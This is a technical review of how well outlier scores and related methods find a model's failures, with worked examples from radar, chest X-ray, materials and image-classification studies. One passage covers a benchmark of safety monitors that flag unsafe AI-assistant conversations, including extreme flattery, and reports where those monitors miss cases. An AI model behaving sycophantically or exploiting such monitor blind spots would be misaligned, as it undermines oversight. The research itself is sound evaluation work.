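Most published comparisons of outlier scores test whether the scores can pick out inputs from another source. A score can do this perfectly and still predict the model's errors poorly. Suppose a test set has 800 familiar inputs, of which the model gets 10% wrong, and 200 inputs from another source. A score that ranks all 200 above the familiar inputs has an AUROC of 1, even if it can't order the inputs within each group. How well such a score finds errors depends on how often the model gets those 200 wrong.

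| Failure rate on the foreign inputs | Share of all failures that are foreign | AUROC for failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.50 |
| 30% | 43% | 0.63 |
| 100% | 71% | 0.86 |

The last row applies to a classifier when all the foreign inputs belong to new classes. For familiar objects in a new style, one of the other rows may fit better. Detection benchmarks that consist mainly of new classes therefore make a score look more useful for finding failures than it would be on a test set with few inputs from new classes.

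Training a model to detect outliers better can make it fail more often. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, which adds images from another collection to the training data and teaches the network to be uncertain about them. Outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of foreign image, but it reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, and by more than 10% on altered images of the familiar classes. They argue that such training makes a model worse at handling changes like noisy images or a new hospital's scanner.

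Failing to detect foreign data isn't necessarily a problem either. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, after training it on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. More than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI, passed as familiar when judged by confidence scores. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model could be confident and right about many of these pairs. Reviewers would want to see only the pairs it got wrong, but the miss rate counts every undetected SNLI pair, whether or not the model labeled it correctly.

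A good result on one foreign collection may not carry over to the next. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which the familiar data have a mean of 0 and the foreign data a mean of 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by the true density of the familiar data treats 2 and −2 as equally unusual and separates the two sources with an AUROC of about 0.86. A wrong density model, with its mean far below 0, treats higher values as more unusual and reaches 0.92. If the foreign data had a mean of −2 instead, the true density would have the same AUROC, but the wrong model's would drop to 0.08.

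They found a similar problem with real embeddings. When they kept only the directions that best separated ImageNet from one foreign collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. With one of the networks, they also tested the directions chosen for one collection on two others, and detection got worse. An auditor can't choose the directions this way without already having examples of the unusual inputs.

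Li and colleagues take these results as evidence that such scores are fundamentally unsuited to detecting foreign data. That criticism applies less to an audit, which uses the scores to look for errors. Yuksekgonul and colleagues say they are not trying to separate familiar inputs from foreign ones. They use almost the same score that Li and colleagues criticise, and it still tracks miscalibration on ImageNet's own test images.

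An auditor with some labelled inputs can choose an outlier score by testing how well it predicts the model's errors. They can run the model on a few thousand labelled inputs that it did not train on, mark each answer right or wrong, and calculate the AUROC for predicting errors from confidence alone and from confidence combined with the outlier score. The labelled inputs should include some of the less familiar kinds that users send. If they all closely resemble the training data, the result may not hold for the inputs at the top of the review list.

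## Whether groups with high average scores contain more failures

An audit ranks whole groups, so it depends on whether groups with high mean scores fail more often than others. Evidence that single outlying inputs fail more often doesn't establish this for groups. Robertson and colleagues did not test whether Angler's unfamiliar topics contained more bad translations. Most other studies use groups defined in advance, such as all the images from one source, and only a few use clusters that an algorithm discovered.

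### Radar images scored by neighbour distance

The clearest warning comes from *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), which studied classifiers that sort radar images into ten classes by target. Real radar images are expensive to collect, so developers often add simulated ones to the training data. Rainey and colleagues trained only on 806 simulated images and added heavy random noise during training. Accuracy on a validation set of real images was between 11% and 26% without the noise and between 73% and 92% with it. They trained 50 copies of the same network from different random starting values and examined four of them, called A to D, in detail.

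Their outlier score was the distance from an image's embedding to its nearest neighbour in a reference set of noisy simulated images. The embeddings came from the penultimate layer and were normalised. They flagged an image if its score was higher than those of 99% of the reference images. The table shows the percentage of images that each model flagged, followed by the percentage it classified correctly.

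| Set of images | Number | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 10,000 | 1.6 / 95.7 | 1.3 / 93.7 | 1.6 / 94.3 | 1.6 / 96.1 |
| Simulated, without noise | 1,345 | 66.2 / 98.4 | 92.0 / 91.0 | 48.3 / 99.1 | 90.6 / 93.5 |
| Measured | 1,345 | 30.2 / 69.0 | 30.3 / 79.9 | 15.8 / 81.1 | 32.1 / 87.2 |
| Measured, from a higher angle | 114 | 87.7 / 26.3 | 88.6 / 67.5 | 81.6 / 44.7 | 95.6 / 80.7 |

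Among the 1,345 measured images, all four models were less accurate on those flagged by the score. Model A classified 52.2% of the flagged images correctly and 76.3% of the others. For the other three models, the difference was 10 to 16 percentage points, and even the smallest difference would be very unlikely by chance. The failure rate among the flagged images was about 1.5 to 1.7 times the rate in the whole measured set, depending on the model.

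The order reversed between the simulated and measured images, with the set flagged more often also classified more accurately. Model B flagged 92.0% of the simulated images without noise and classified 91.0% of that set correctly, whereas it flagged 30.3% of the measured images and classified 79.9% of them correctly. The other three models show the same reversal. This is probably because removing the noise makes the target easier to recognise but also makes the image unlike anything in the reference set. Similarly, a translation system trained on messages full of typing errors might translate carefully edited text well even though that text is unlike its training data.

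Suppose an auditor of model A has a test set made up of these two groups and ranks them by the share of flagged images. The simulated images would rank first, but reviewers would find about three failures in 200 of them, compared with about 62 in 200 measured images. The top-ranked group would have a lift of about 0.1, so the auditor would find far more failures by choosing images at random.

### How an association can reverse between groups

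Model C shows that the relationship between a score and failure can run in one direction within every group and in the opposite direction overall. The last row of the next table adds up the published counts for the two groups.

| Images | Flagged | Correct | Not flagged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without noise | 650 | 98.3% | 695 | 99.9% |
| Measured | 213 | 72.3% | 1,132 | 82.8% |
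| Both together | 863 | 91.9% | 1,827 | 89.3% |

Flagged images had lower accuracy than the others in both groups but higher accuracy when the groups were combined, an example of Simpson's paradox. The easy simulated images make up 75% of the flagged images and only 38% of the others, which raises the flagged images' combined accuracy.

Ranking by group mean is especially exposed to this problem, because averaging removes the differences within each group. Suppose an input's chance of failure follows a simple rule:

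chance of failure = failure rate of its group + *b* · (its score − group mean score)

The number *b* measures how strongly the score predicts failure within a group. The differences in brackets average zero over the group, so *b* does not affect the group's failure rate. A strong association within groups therefore does not show how failure rates compare between groups.

For example, insurance sentences might have a mean score of 2 and a failure rate of 5%, while medical sentences have a mean score of 1 and a failure rate of 20%. If *b* = 0.05, a medical sentence with a score of 2 has a 25% chance of failure, compared with 20% for the average medical sentence. The score helps in choosing which medical sentences to read, but ranking the clusters by mean score puts insurance first, even though medical sentences fail more often. If *b* is zero and the medical cluster has the higher mean, the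 clusters are ranked correctly, but the score doesn't help in choosing sentences within either cluster.

An auditor can test whether outlier scores predict failures by having reviewers read a random sample from every cluster, including clusters with low scores. The correlation between the clusters' mean scores and their failure rates shows whether clusters with higher scores tend to have higher failure rates. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring inputs from the same cluster shows whether the score also predicts failures within a cluster.

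The first of these tests takes a lot of reviewing. Suppose there are 20 clusters, their true failure rates average 10% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and reviewers read 40 inputs from each, or 800 in total. Each measured failure rate then also has a sampling error of almost 5 points, which would reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to about 0.44. With 20 clusters, a correlation of that size is borderline statistically significant.

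### Images from a higher angle

The high-elevation images are also measured images, but the radar pointed down at about 30 degrees instead of 13.5 to 17.5. They include only two of the ten classes. Rainey and colleagues correctly predicted that the models would flag most of these images and classify them less accurately.

The high-elevation images are evidence in favour of ranking groups. For models A, C and D, they had the largest share of flagged images of the four sets and the lowest accuracy, so an auditor who reviewed only the top group would have chosen the right one. For model B, they again had the lowest accuracy, but the simulated images without noise ranked slightly higher.

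But the share of images a model flagged was a poor guide to how badly it performed. Model D flagged the most high-elevation images, 95.6%, and was the most accurate on them. Across all 50 models, average accuracy per class on this set ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, although the models differed only in their random starting values. Most models left too few images in the set unflagged for a useful comparison with the flagged ones, and Model D left only five.

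Rainey and colleagues also checked whether models that flagged fewer images in a set were more accurate on it. Across the 50 models, the correlation between accuracy and the share of unflagged images was 0.36 for the measured images (*p* = 0.01). It was 0.26 for the simulated images without noise, 0.02 for the high-elevation images and −0.13 for the noisy simulated images, but none of these three was statistically significant. Even the 0.36 correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy, so an auditor can't choose between two models by how many inputs each flags. These correlations compare different models on the same images, so they don't test how well the score ranks groups for a single model.

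Two further sets contained grey-scale photographs of small objects and images of pure noise. All four models flagged every image in both sets. None of the images belonged to any of the classifiers' classes, so Rainey and colleagues could not measure accuracy. In an audit, such sets would top the list, and reviewers would record them as inputs outside the task.

The study has several limits as evidence about audits:

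- The groups are four data sets from known sources or viewing angles, not clusters that an algorithm discovered.
- Of the 1,345 simulated images without noise, 806 are clean originals of the training images, which probably raises accuracy on that set.
- The measured set includes the images that Rainey and colleagues used to choose the noise level, so the models may do better on it than on new measured images.
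- The results report the share of images above a threshold, which could rank the groups differently from a mean score.
- All 50 models have the same small architecture and learned the same narrow task.

The second and third limits affect the exact accuracies but probably don't explain the reversal. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this way of detecting outliers is not a good proxy for whether a model can do its task. Their results support that conclusion for comparisons between groups, but the consistent differences within the measured images show that the score was still informative for that group.

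### Chest X-rays in very small clusters

Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, did use discovered clusters. They trained a separate classifier for each of three findings: consolidation (filled lung tissue), atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). All the training images came from CheXpert, a Stanford collection. They tested the classifiers on CheXpert and on three collections from elsewhere, PadChest, MIMIC and NIH.

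Halimi and colleagues grouped the test images by texture instead of content. A Fourier transform separates each image into gradual changes in brightness, such as the outline of the chest, and rapid ones, such as grain. Averaging the strength of each frequency over all directions gives a short profile of the image. They grouped these profiles using agglomerative clustering, then merged all clusters of fewer than ten images into one outlier group.

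Under this definition, whether an input is an outlier depends on the size of its cluster in the test set, not on its distance from the training data. The merged group is therefore more like a set of inputs not assigned to any cluster than a group with high outlier scores.

For comparison, Halimi and colleagues also selected outliers with Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score, which does use the training data. The table shows the AUROC for all the test images and how much higher or lower it was for each group of outliers.

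| Finding | Collection | All test images | Merged tiny clusters | Mahalanobis outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | PadChest | 0.848 | −0.072 | +0.023 |
| Consolidation | MIMIC | 0.765 | −0.190 | +0.076 |
| Consolidation | NIH | 0.793 | −0.021 | +0.029 |
| Atelectasis | PadChest | 0.888 | +0.043 | −0.124 |
| Atelectasis | MIMIC | 0.739 | −0.209 | −0.139 |
| Atelectasis | NIH | 0.778 | −0.041 | +0.110 |
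| Pleural effusion | PadChest | 0.920 | +0.036 | −0.063 |
| Pleural effusion | MIMIC | 0.787 | −0.127 | −0.052 |
| Pleural effusion | NIH | 0.835 | −0.190 | −0.081 |

The merged tiny clusters did worse than the other clusters in seven of the nine comparisons, and by 0.086 on average over all nine. They did better for atelectasis and pleural effusion in PadChest. On CheXpert, the source of the training images, they did not perform markedly differently from the other clusters. Halimi and colleagues think this is because the classifier had learned to handle the full range of textures in that collection.

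The Mahalanobis outliers are closer to what an audit would select, but the evidence that they contain more failures is weaker. The classifier did worse on them in five comparisons and better in four, with an average change of only −0.025. Halimi and colleagues compare the methods by absolute change, which is 0.103 for the tiny clusters and 0.077 for the Mahalanobis outliers. By that measure, a group the classifier handles unusually well counts as a success, but reviewing it wouldn't help an auditor find failures.

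The test collections for the nine comparisons had only 400 to 1,386 images each, so the merged groups may have been small, and an AUROC from a small group is imprecise. The differences of −0.021 and −0.041 could easily be due to chance. Halimi and colleagues did check for chance in a related experiment with larger clusters. They compared the spread of AUROC across texture clusters with the spread across random groups that had the same sizes and share of positive cases. The spread was larger across the texture clusters, sometimes nearly twice as large. Texture therefore seems to be related to performance, but the experiment doesn't test whether clusters far from the training data do worst.

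### A safety classifier and harmless conversations in Swahili

An unfamiliar group can also contain no failures. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether outlier scores help a safety classifier, a model that reads conversations with an AI assistant and flags unsafe ones. Their benchmark, MOOD, has seven test sets of unsafe conversations. Each set contains a kind of bad behaviour, such as extreme flattery, that they kept out of the classifier's training data. They defined all seven groups in advance.

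They added the outlier score to the classifier's own score:

combined score = classifier score + *λ* · outlier score

They chose the largest weight *λ* that did not reduce the number of familiar unsafe conversations the classifier caught, then set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. A classifier based on the language model Gemma 2 9B caught an average of 38.8% of unsafe conversations without an outlier score, 44.8% with a Mahalanobis score, and 45.7% with both a Mahalanobis score and perplexity. The gain was uneven, and every method caught less than 20% of the unsafe conversations on three of the seven test sets.

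To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated safe conversations into Swahili. The classifier alone flagged none of them, but the version with the Mahalanobis score flagged 98.4%. In an audit for unsafe conversations, a cluster of these translations would probably have a very high mean outlier score and contain no failures.

The work these false alarms create for reviewers depends on how common such conversations are. If 1,000 of 100,000 safe conversations were in Swahili and the rest were familiar, the combined method would flag about 984 of the Swahili conversations and 990 of the others. The 1% rate that Feng and colleagues fixed for familiar conversations therefore understates the reviewers' work in a more varied test set.

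Feng and colleagues reduced the false alarm rate to 7.6% by adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, and the average share of unsafe conversations caught stayed at 44.8%. An auditor can also add inputs from a high-outlier group to the reference data after reviewers have found nothing wrong in the group. This lowers the scores of later inputs from that group, including any failures, so the auditor should include a random sample from the group in future reviews.

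### Materials grouped by their distance from the training data

Studies in materials science support the expected pattern much more strongly. Their models predict a number, such as the energy released when a compound forms, so researchers measure the size of the error instead of counting failures. The models take a list of the material's known properties as input, and researchers measure distances between these lists instead of between embeddings.

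Askanazi and Grinberg (2023), in *Distance-based Analysis of Machine Learning Prediction Reliability for Datasets in Materials Science*, tested models on twelve data sets, seven of them about materials. If *d*ⱼ is the distance from a test input to training input *j*, their score is

*D* = 1 / Σⱼ (1/*d*ⱼ)

Close training inputs lower the score most. With two training inputs at distances 1 and 2, *D* is 0.67, and with both at distance 4, it is 2. Askanazi and Grinberg sorted the test inputs by this score and divided them into equal groups. The average error rose with *D* in eleven of the twelve data sets, though it fluctuated strongly in about half. The exception was a data set on the area of forest fires, and they suspect that its recorded features contain too little information about the outcome.

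In four data sets, Askanazi and Grinberg found little or no relation between error and distance until they removed the correlations between the features. When features are correlated, the same information is counted several times in the distance. The Mahalanobis distance also corrects for this.

Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, found a similar trend with kernel density. They divided the density at each input by the highest density at any training input and subtracted the result from one, so the score runs from 0 where training data are densest to 1 where there are none nearby. They clustered the data and held out clusters to obtain unfamiliar test inputs, then pooled the predictions and sorted them into bins by score. When a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted the strength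 of steel, its predictions were worse than always guessing the average strength in the three bins with scores above 0.85, and better in all the others.

Schultz and colleagues repeated this with five data sets and four types of model. In 16 of the 20 combinations, one threshold perfectly separated the bins that did better than guessing from those that did not. No threshold perfectly separated individual predictions in any combination. They warn that the perfect results depend on how they formed the bins, and that choosing the best threshold for the same data can make the separation look better than it is. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applied a similar method to 33 material properties. For 30 of them, the method was right more than 80% of the time about whether the prediction error was acceptable.

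These results are consistent, but the groups are ranges of the outlier score, not clusters of similar inputs. A range can mix oxides, metals and salts that are equally far from the training data. If most distant materials are hard to predict but one distant family is easy, the error will still rise from range to range, and the easy family will not be visible. In an audit, that family might form its own cluster and rank near the top of the list.

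### Chemical families and discovered clusters

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, used groups of materials that chemists had defined long before, by element, position in the periodic table or crystal symmetry. They removed one group, such as all compounds that contain magnesium, from the training data, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the missing group. They did this for more than 700 combinations of group and database.

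Li, Rubungo and colleagues removed one element at a time from the training data, which came from a database called the Materials Project, and tested how well models predicted the missing group. Their best model had an *R*² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. An *R*² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the group's average. Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were among the exceptions. The size of the remaining training set explained little of the difference in accuracy between elements.

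Coverage by the training data explained more. Li, Rubungo and colleagues estimated the density of the training data on a UMAP map of the embeddings, as Angler does. The easy groups lay mostly in well-covered regions and the hard groups mostly outside them. About 76% of the magnesium compounds were in covered regions, compared with 13% of the oxygen compounds. Density also predicted accuracy within groups. The few covered oxygen compounds had an *R*² above 0.9, and the rest had an *R*² close to 0.

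The name of a group is a poor guide to how well a model will do on it. The model had trained only on materials with fewer than five elements, but 92% of a group with five or more lay in regions covered by the training data, and its average error there was lower than on ordinary test data. A reviewer who knew only the group's description might have put it first, whereas an outlier score would correctly have ranked it low.

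This is the best evidence that groups with high outlier scores can contain more errors, because the groups differ in content and the pattern holds both between and within them. However, density did not match error perfectly. The models had also seen no examples of the missing group, whereas an audit often compares groups with a few training examples to groups with many.

Li, Rubungo and colleagues also found that more training data did not necessarily help. In a larger database, the error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million materials, none of which contained hydrogen. To fix a weakness in an unfamiliar group, a developer may therefore need data from that group.

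The evidence on discovered clusters is less clear. In *Machine Learning for Electrode Materials*, Wu, Hargreaves and colleagues (2026) used DBSCAN to find 14 clusters on a two-dimensional map of 5,574 battery materials, then held out each cluster in turn. Errors were lower on the more central clusters, as expected, but Wu and colleagues note that these clusters were also larger.

Errors on held-out clusters are also hard to compare, because each comes from a model trained on different data. *Assessing data-driven predictions of band gap and electrical conductivity* (2024) describes a data set in which one cluster contained about 95% of all the oxides. Removing that cluster leaves the model with fewer training examples and almost no information about oxides, so a large error could reflect either loss as well as the cluster's distance from the rest of the data. Using smaller clusters would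 make the training sets more alike but would also leave close relatives of the test materials in the training data.

An auditor doesn't have this difficulty, because the model and its training set stay the same while reviewers compare the clusters. A direct test would therefore use one finished model, find clusters in its test set, and compare each cluster's mean outlier score with its failure rate.

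## Failures that lie close to the training data

Some clusters may have many failures but low outlier scores, because their inputs resemble the training data, at least in the chosen embedding. The causes of these failures include overlapping classes, wrong labels in the training set, misleading cues that the model has learned, and embeddings that leave out the decisive feature. Auditors can find many of these failures by other methods, but most of those methods require labels or reviewers' judgements.

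### Overlapping classes and wrong training labels

Some handwritten digits look as much like a 4 as a 9, even to an expert. If the training set contains plenty of such digits, a new one gets a low outlier score. The classifier will still misclassify some of them, and more training data won't change that. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that ambiguous and clear digits had overlapping densities, so a density score could not separate them.

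Low confidence is a better guide to ambiguity, but it has other causes too. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) examined the 300 images from a test set of 10,000 digits on which a classifier's probabilities were most spread out. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were not valid digits, and some were clear digits that the classifier had failed to learn. The clear ones are useful for an auditor to find, since better training could fix those errors.

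Weiss and colleagues also compared 16 methods for detecting troublesome images. The methods best at finding ambiguous images did worse on invalid, out-of-distribution and adversarial ones, and vice versa. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) describes a similar trade-off. Scores based on a network's embeddings were better than confidence at detecting out-of-distribution medical images, but worse at detecting failures.

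Wrong training labels can cause failures that neither kind of score detects. Suppose the training leaflets repeatedly leave "once" untranslated in "once a day", although *once* means eleven in Spanish. The translation system learns the mistake and repeats it with high confidence, and a new sentence with "once a day" has many close neighbours in the training set. A reviewer who reads Spanish would notice the error immediately, but only if the sentence is selected for review.

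### Where a white dog would look unusual

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs using a training set in which all the dogs are black and all the cats are white or brown. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may ignore everything else. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues call such confident errors "unknown unknowns".

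The white dog's outlier score depends on what the embedding records. Suppose one coordinate gives the colour (0 for black, 0.5 for brown, 1 for white) and another gives the animal (0 for a cat, 1 for a dog).

| What the embedding records | Nearest training images to the white dog | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | White cats | 0 |
| Animal only | Black dogs | 0 |
| Colour and animal | White cats and black dogs | 1 |

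The training set contains white animals and dogs, so only the combination is new. An embedding has to record both colour and species to show that the combination is new. A classifier that relies entirely on colour may have a last layer like the first row. Scores tied to the predicted class don't help in that case, because the white dog also looks like a typical member of the class "cat".

When both features are recorded, the Mahalanobis distance shows the new combination especially clearly because it accounts for the correlation between colour and animal. If half the training images show black dogs, a quarter show white cats and a quarter show brown cats, the black dogs lie at a distance of 1 from the overall mean, the cats at 1.7 and the white dog at 5.7. A real embedding has hundreds of other coordinates, and their variation can hide the difference.

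An off-the-shelf embedding probably records both colour and animal, so it is the better choice if the auditor suspects a misleading cue. The audited model's own embedding becomes less useful as the cue gets stronger. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) found that detection became much worse when they increased the correlation between a misleading feature and the label in the training set.

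Even a network trained on many classes may lack some of the information needed to distinguish foreign images from familiar ones. Li and colleagues took embeddings from four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on examples of both kinds of image. The classifier still could not cleanly separate the more difficult foreign collections from ImageNet. They treat the remaining error as a limit for any score based on the embeddings, which is a slight overstatement because a non-linear method might separate images that a linear one can't.

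### Spending a labelling budget adaptively

Lakkaraju and colleagues propose a search that doesn't use the training data. It looks only at inputs that the model confidently assigns to one class, such as "cat", and a person checks them one at a time. The search works as follows:

1. Divide the inputs into parts with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
2. Check one randomly chosen input from every part.
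3. Give each part a value based on the errors found there so far, plus a bonus if reviewers have checked few of its inputs.
4. Check a random input from the part with the highest value, update the values, and repeat until the budget runs out.

In a simplified form, the value of a part is

value = share of errors so far + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of inputs checked in all parts and *n* the number checked in this one. Suppose reviewers have found four errors among ten images in part A and none among two in part B. The values are 1.10 for A and 1.58 for B, so the next image comes from B. After three more images from B without an error, A has the higher value (1.14 against 1.04), and the search returns to it. The full method also subtracts the cost of checking an input and gives older results less weight as a part runs out of unchecked inputs.

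Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. They split them equally into training and test sets, then kept only black dogs and non-black cats in the training set. They used the known labels as the reviewers' answers, and the budget covered 20% of the images that the model confidently labelled "cat". The method selected many images to check from a part with white chihuahuas and another with brown dogs, but few from a part with white cats.

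The method of Lakkaraju and colleagues did better than choosing images at random, by low confidence, or by distance from the training images. One of the distance rankings used the nearest training image, which is the k-nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. This is direct evidence that an outlier ranking can be a poor way to find confident errors. However, the images were represented by simple patches, not by a modern embedding, and Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the gap in the training data themselves.

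The method works only if the errors are concentrated in some of the parts and the available features can distinguish them. With colour as the only feature, white dogs and white cats would fall in the same part, and the search could do no better than chance within it. An auditor also can't use the share of errors among the checked inputs to estimate the error rate of the whole test set, because the search is designed to favour parts with many errors.

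### Confusion between classes

An earlier method found difficult inputs without labels by measuring how much several networks disagreed about them. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, trained a group of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting values. For each test image, they averaged the networks' class probabilities and calculated the entropy of the result, −Σ *p* ln *p*. They called the average of this entropy over training the confusion score.

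If one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives "dog" 0.9, the average probability of each is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If both give "cat" 0.9, the entropy is 0.33. The score is therefore high when the networks disagree or are all uncertain.

Şimşek and colleagues compared CIFAR-10's test images with three other collections that have the same ten classes. The average confusion score rose from 0.36 on the original test set to between 0.54 and 0.64 on the others, and accuracy fell from 83% to between 57% and 71%. Most of the additional errors were on images with high confusion scores, so the score would have been useful for choosing images to review.

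On images with low outlier scores, the networks all classified some planes over the sea as ships and some dogs with pointed ears as cats. They had learned the same cues from the same training set, so training more networks on it would not have exposed these mistakes. Similarly, networks trained on black dogs and white or brown cats could all classify a white dog as a cat. Other apparent errors on low-scoring images came from wrong labels, such as cars labelled as trucks.

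These were small image classifiers from 2022. Training several copies of a large current model just for an audit would rarely be practical. The score also requires a list of classes, so it doesn't apply directly to translation.

### The Spotlight and regions with high loss

If the test set has labels, an auditor can look for groups of errors directly. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the model's last-layer embeddings for a region where the average loss is high. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, so calculating it requires a label for every input. An input at distance *d* from the centre of the region gets the weight

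weight = max(1 − *τ* · *d*², 0)

and the search adjusts the centre and *τ* to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. With *τ* = 0.25, an input at the centre has a weight of 1, one at distance 1 has 0.75, and any at distance 2 or more has none. If the first two have losses of 3 and 1, the weighted average is 2.14. A minimum total weight, usually 2% of the images or 5% of other kinds of data, prevents the search from settling on a few extreme errors. To find another region, the search reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and starts again.

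In a test on photographs of faces, the regions included profile views, Asian children and faces in shadow. On Amazon reviews, one region contained reviews in Spanish, which the English-trained model consistently classified as negative. An outlier score might have found the Spanish reviews without using labels. The individual reviews with the highest losses were nearly all mislabelled, so looking for regions rather than single errors helped separate weaknesses in the model from mistakes in the data. The results for chest X-rays and a question-answering test were less clear.

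d'Eon and colleagues also compared the regions with ordinary clusters. On three of four data sets, the first region had a higher average loss than any of the 20 or 50 clusters. They warn that the method may fail for a model that has learned a misleading cue. If a classifier of land and water birds relies on the background, its embeddings mostly describe backgrounds, and no region will contain mainly one type of bird. A search that finds nothing therefore doesn't prove that the model has no systematic errors.

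### Clustering by influence from the training data

*Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) groups test inputs by which training examples affect them. A training example's influence on a test input is an estimate of how much the model's loss on that input would change if the model were retrained without that example. The paper's method, InfEmbed, represents each training example and test input as a vector, so that the dot product of two vectors estimates this influence. It then clusters the test inputs' vectors with k-means. The method requires test labels, the training data and access to the model's parameters.

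Labels allow InfEmbed to separate inputs that have identical embeddings. In a simplified version that considers only the last layer, the similarity of two test inputs is

similarity = [(**y** − **p**) · (**y**′ − **p**′)] × [**z** · **z**′]

Here **z** and **z**′ are the embeddings, **p** and **p**′ are the predicted probabilities, and **y** and **y**′ have a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for the other. Suppose two white dogs and a white cat have the same embedding, and the classifier gives each a 0.9 probability of being a cat. With the classes ordered cat, dog, **y** − **p** is (−0.9, 0.9) for each dog and (0.1, −0.1) for the cat. The first bracket is 1.62 for the two dogs but −0.18 for a dog and the cat, so k-means tends to put the dogs in one cluster and the cat in another.

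Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on models with planted weaknesses. They measured precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered group that belong to the planted one. InfEmbed did better than Domino, which groups inputs by content, label and prediction, in eight of nine comparisons. On natural images, for example, it scored 0.65 against 0.40 when the planted group was rare in the training set, and 0.55 against 0.45 when the training set contained a misleading cue. On a separate benchmark, it found 91% of the planted weaknesses, compared with 85% for the next best method. However, 15% of its findings were false, compared with 7% for that method.

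On news articles, nine of its 25 clusters had an accuracy of at most 10% and together contained about 92% of a BERT model's errors. This concentration is partly expected, because the similarity formula already separates errors from correct answers. The contents of the clusters are more informative. In one, the model had classified 45 business articles as world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. Another contained 139 articles, mostly labelled "science and technology" but classified as business, and many of those labels may be wrong.

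Wang and colleagues can also list the training examples that most increase a group's loss. They added a visible tag, a stripe or a blur to the training X-rays of one age group, then used InfEmbed to find that the model failed on test X-rays of that age group without the mark. About 80% of the training examples that most increased the loss on these X-rays had the mark. A person still has to recognise what those examples have in common, and the test set must include inputs that expose the error.

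### Recent methods that use concepts and medical records

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of network that first predicts concepts a person can understand, such as "blonde hair", and then predicts the class from those concepts. It takes only the inputs that the network misclassified and groups them with a Gaussian mixture fitted to the concept predictions. It requires a class label and concept labels. The table gives the precision at 10 of CB-SLICE and four other methods, all applied to networks of this type. GEORGE clusters the embeddings within each class.

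| Data set | Domino | GEORGE | Spotlight | K-means | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| Faces | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The comparison favours CB-SLICE because the concepts included the features that defined the planted groups, such as the background of the bird pictures. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may not have labels for the relevant concepts. CB-SLICE also starts with only the errors, which Konforti and colleagues suggest is a likely reason for its advantage. The low values for k-means matter for outlier audits, which usually cluster inputs without knowing the errors. But the test allowed at most 20 clusters, and more might have separated the planted groups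 better.

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* describes a method for chest X-ray classifiers. The method requires labels but no access to the training data or the model's internal layers. It combines embeddings of the image, the written report and technical details such as the camera position. A Gaussian mixture then groups the X-rays by these embeddings, the label and the prediction. The next table shows the precision at 10 for three planted causes of failure. The baseline is the share of all misclassified images that have the planted feature.

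| Cause of failure | All errors together | Image embedding only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading cue (medical devices) | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Rare group (side views) | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Wrong training labels (frontal views) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The 0.91 came from the technical details alone, which include whether an X-ray is a side view, so the method had the answer in its input. Wrong labels were the hardest cause to find, and only three of the seven combinations did better than the baseline. All these values are probably higher than a real audit would get, because they come from the best-matching of up to five groups in each run, and an auditor wouldn't know which group that was.

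### Choosing a method by the labels available

The labels an auditor has, or can afford, largely determine which of these methods are usable.

| Labels | Usable methods | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outlier scores, confidence, confusion score | Training data for outlier scores; several trained networks for the confusion score |
| A few, as reviewers supply them | Adaptive search | Features that can distinguish the weak groups |
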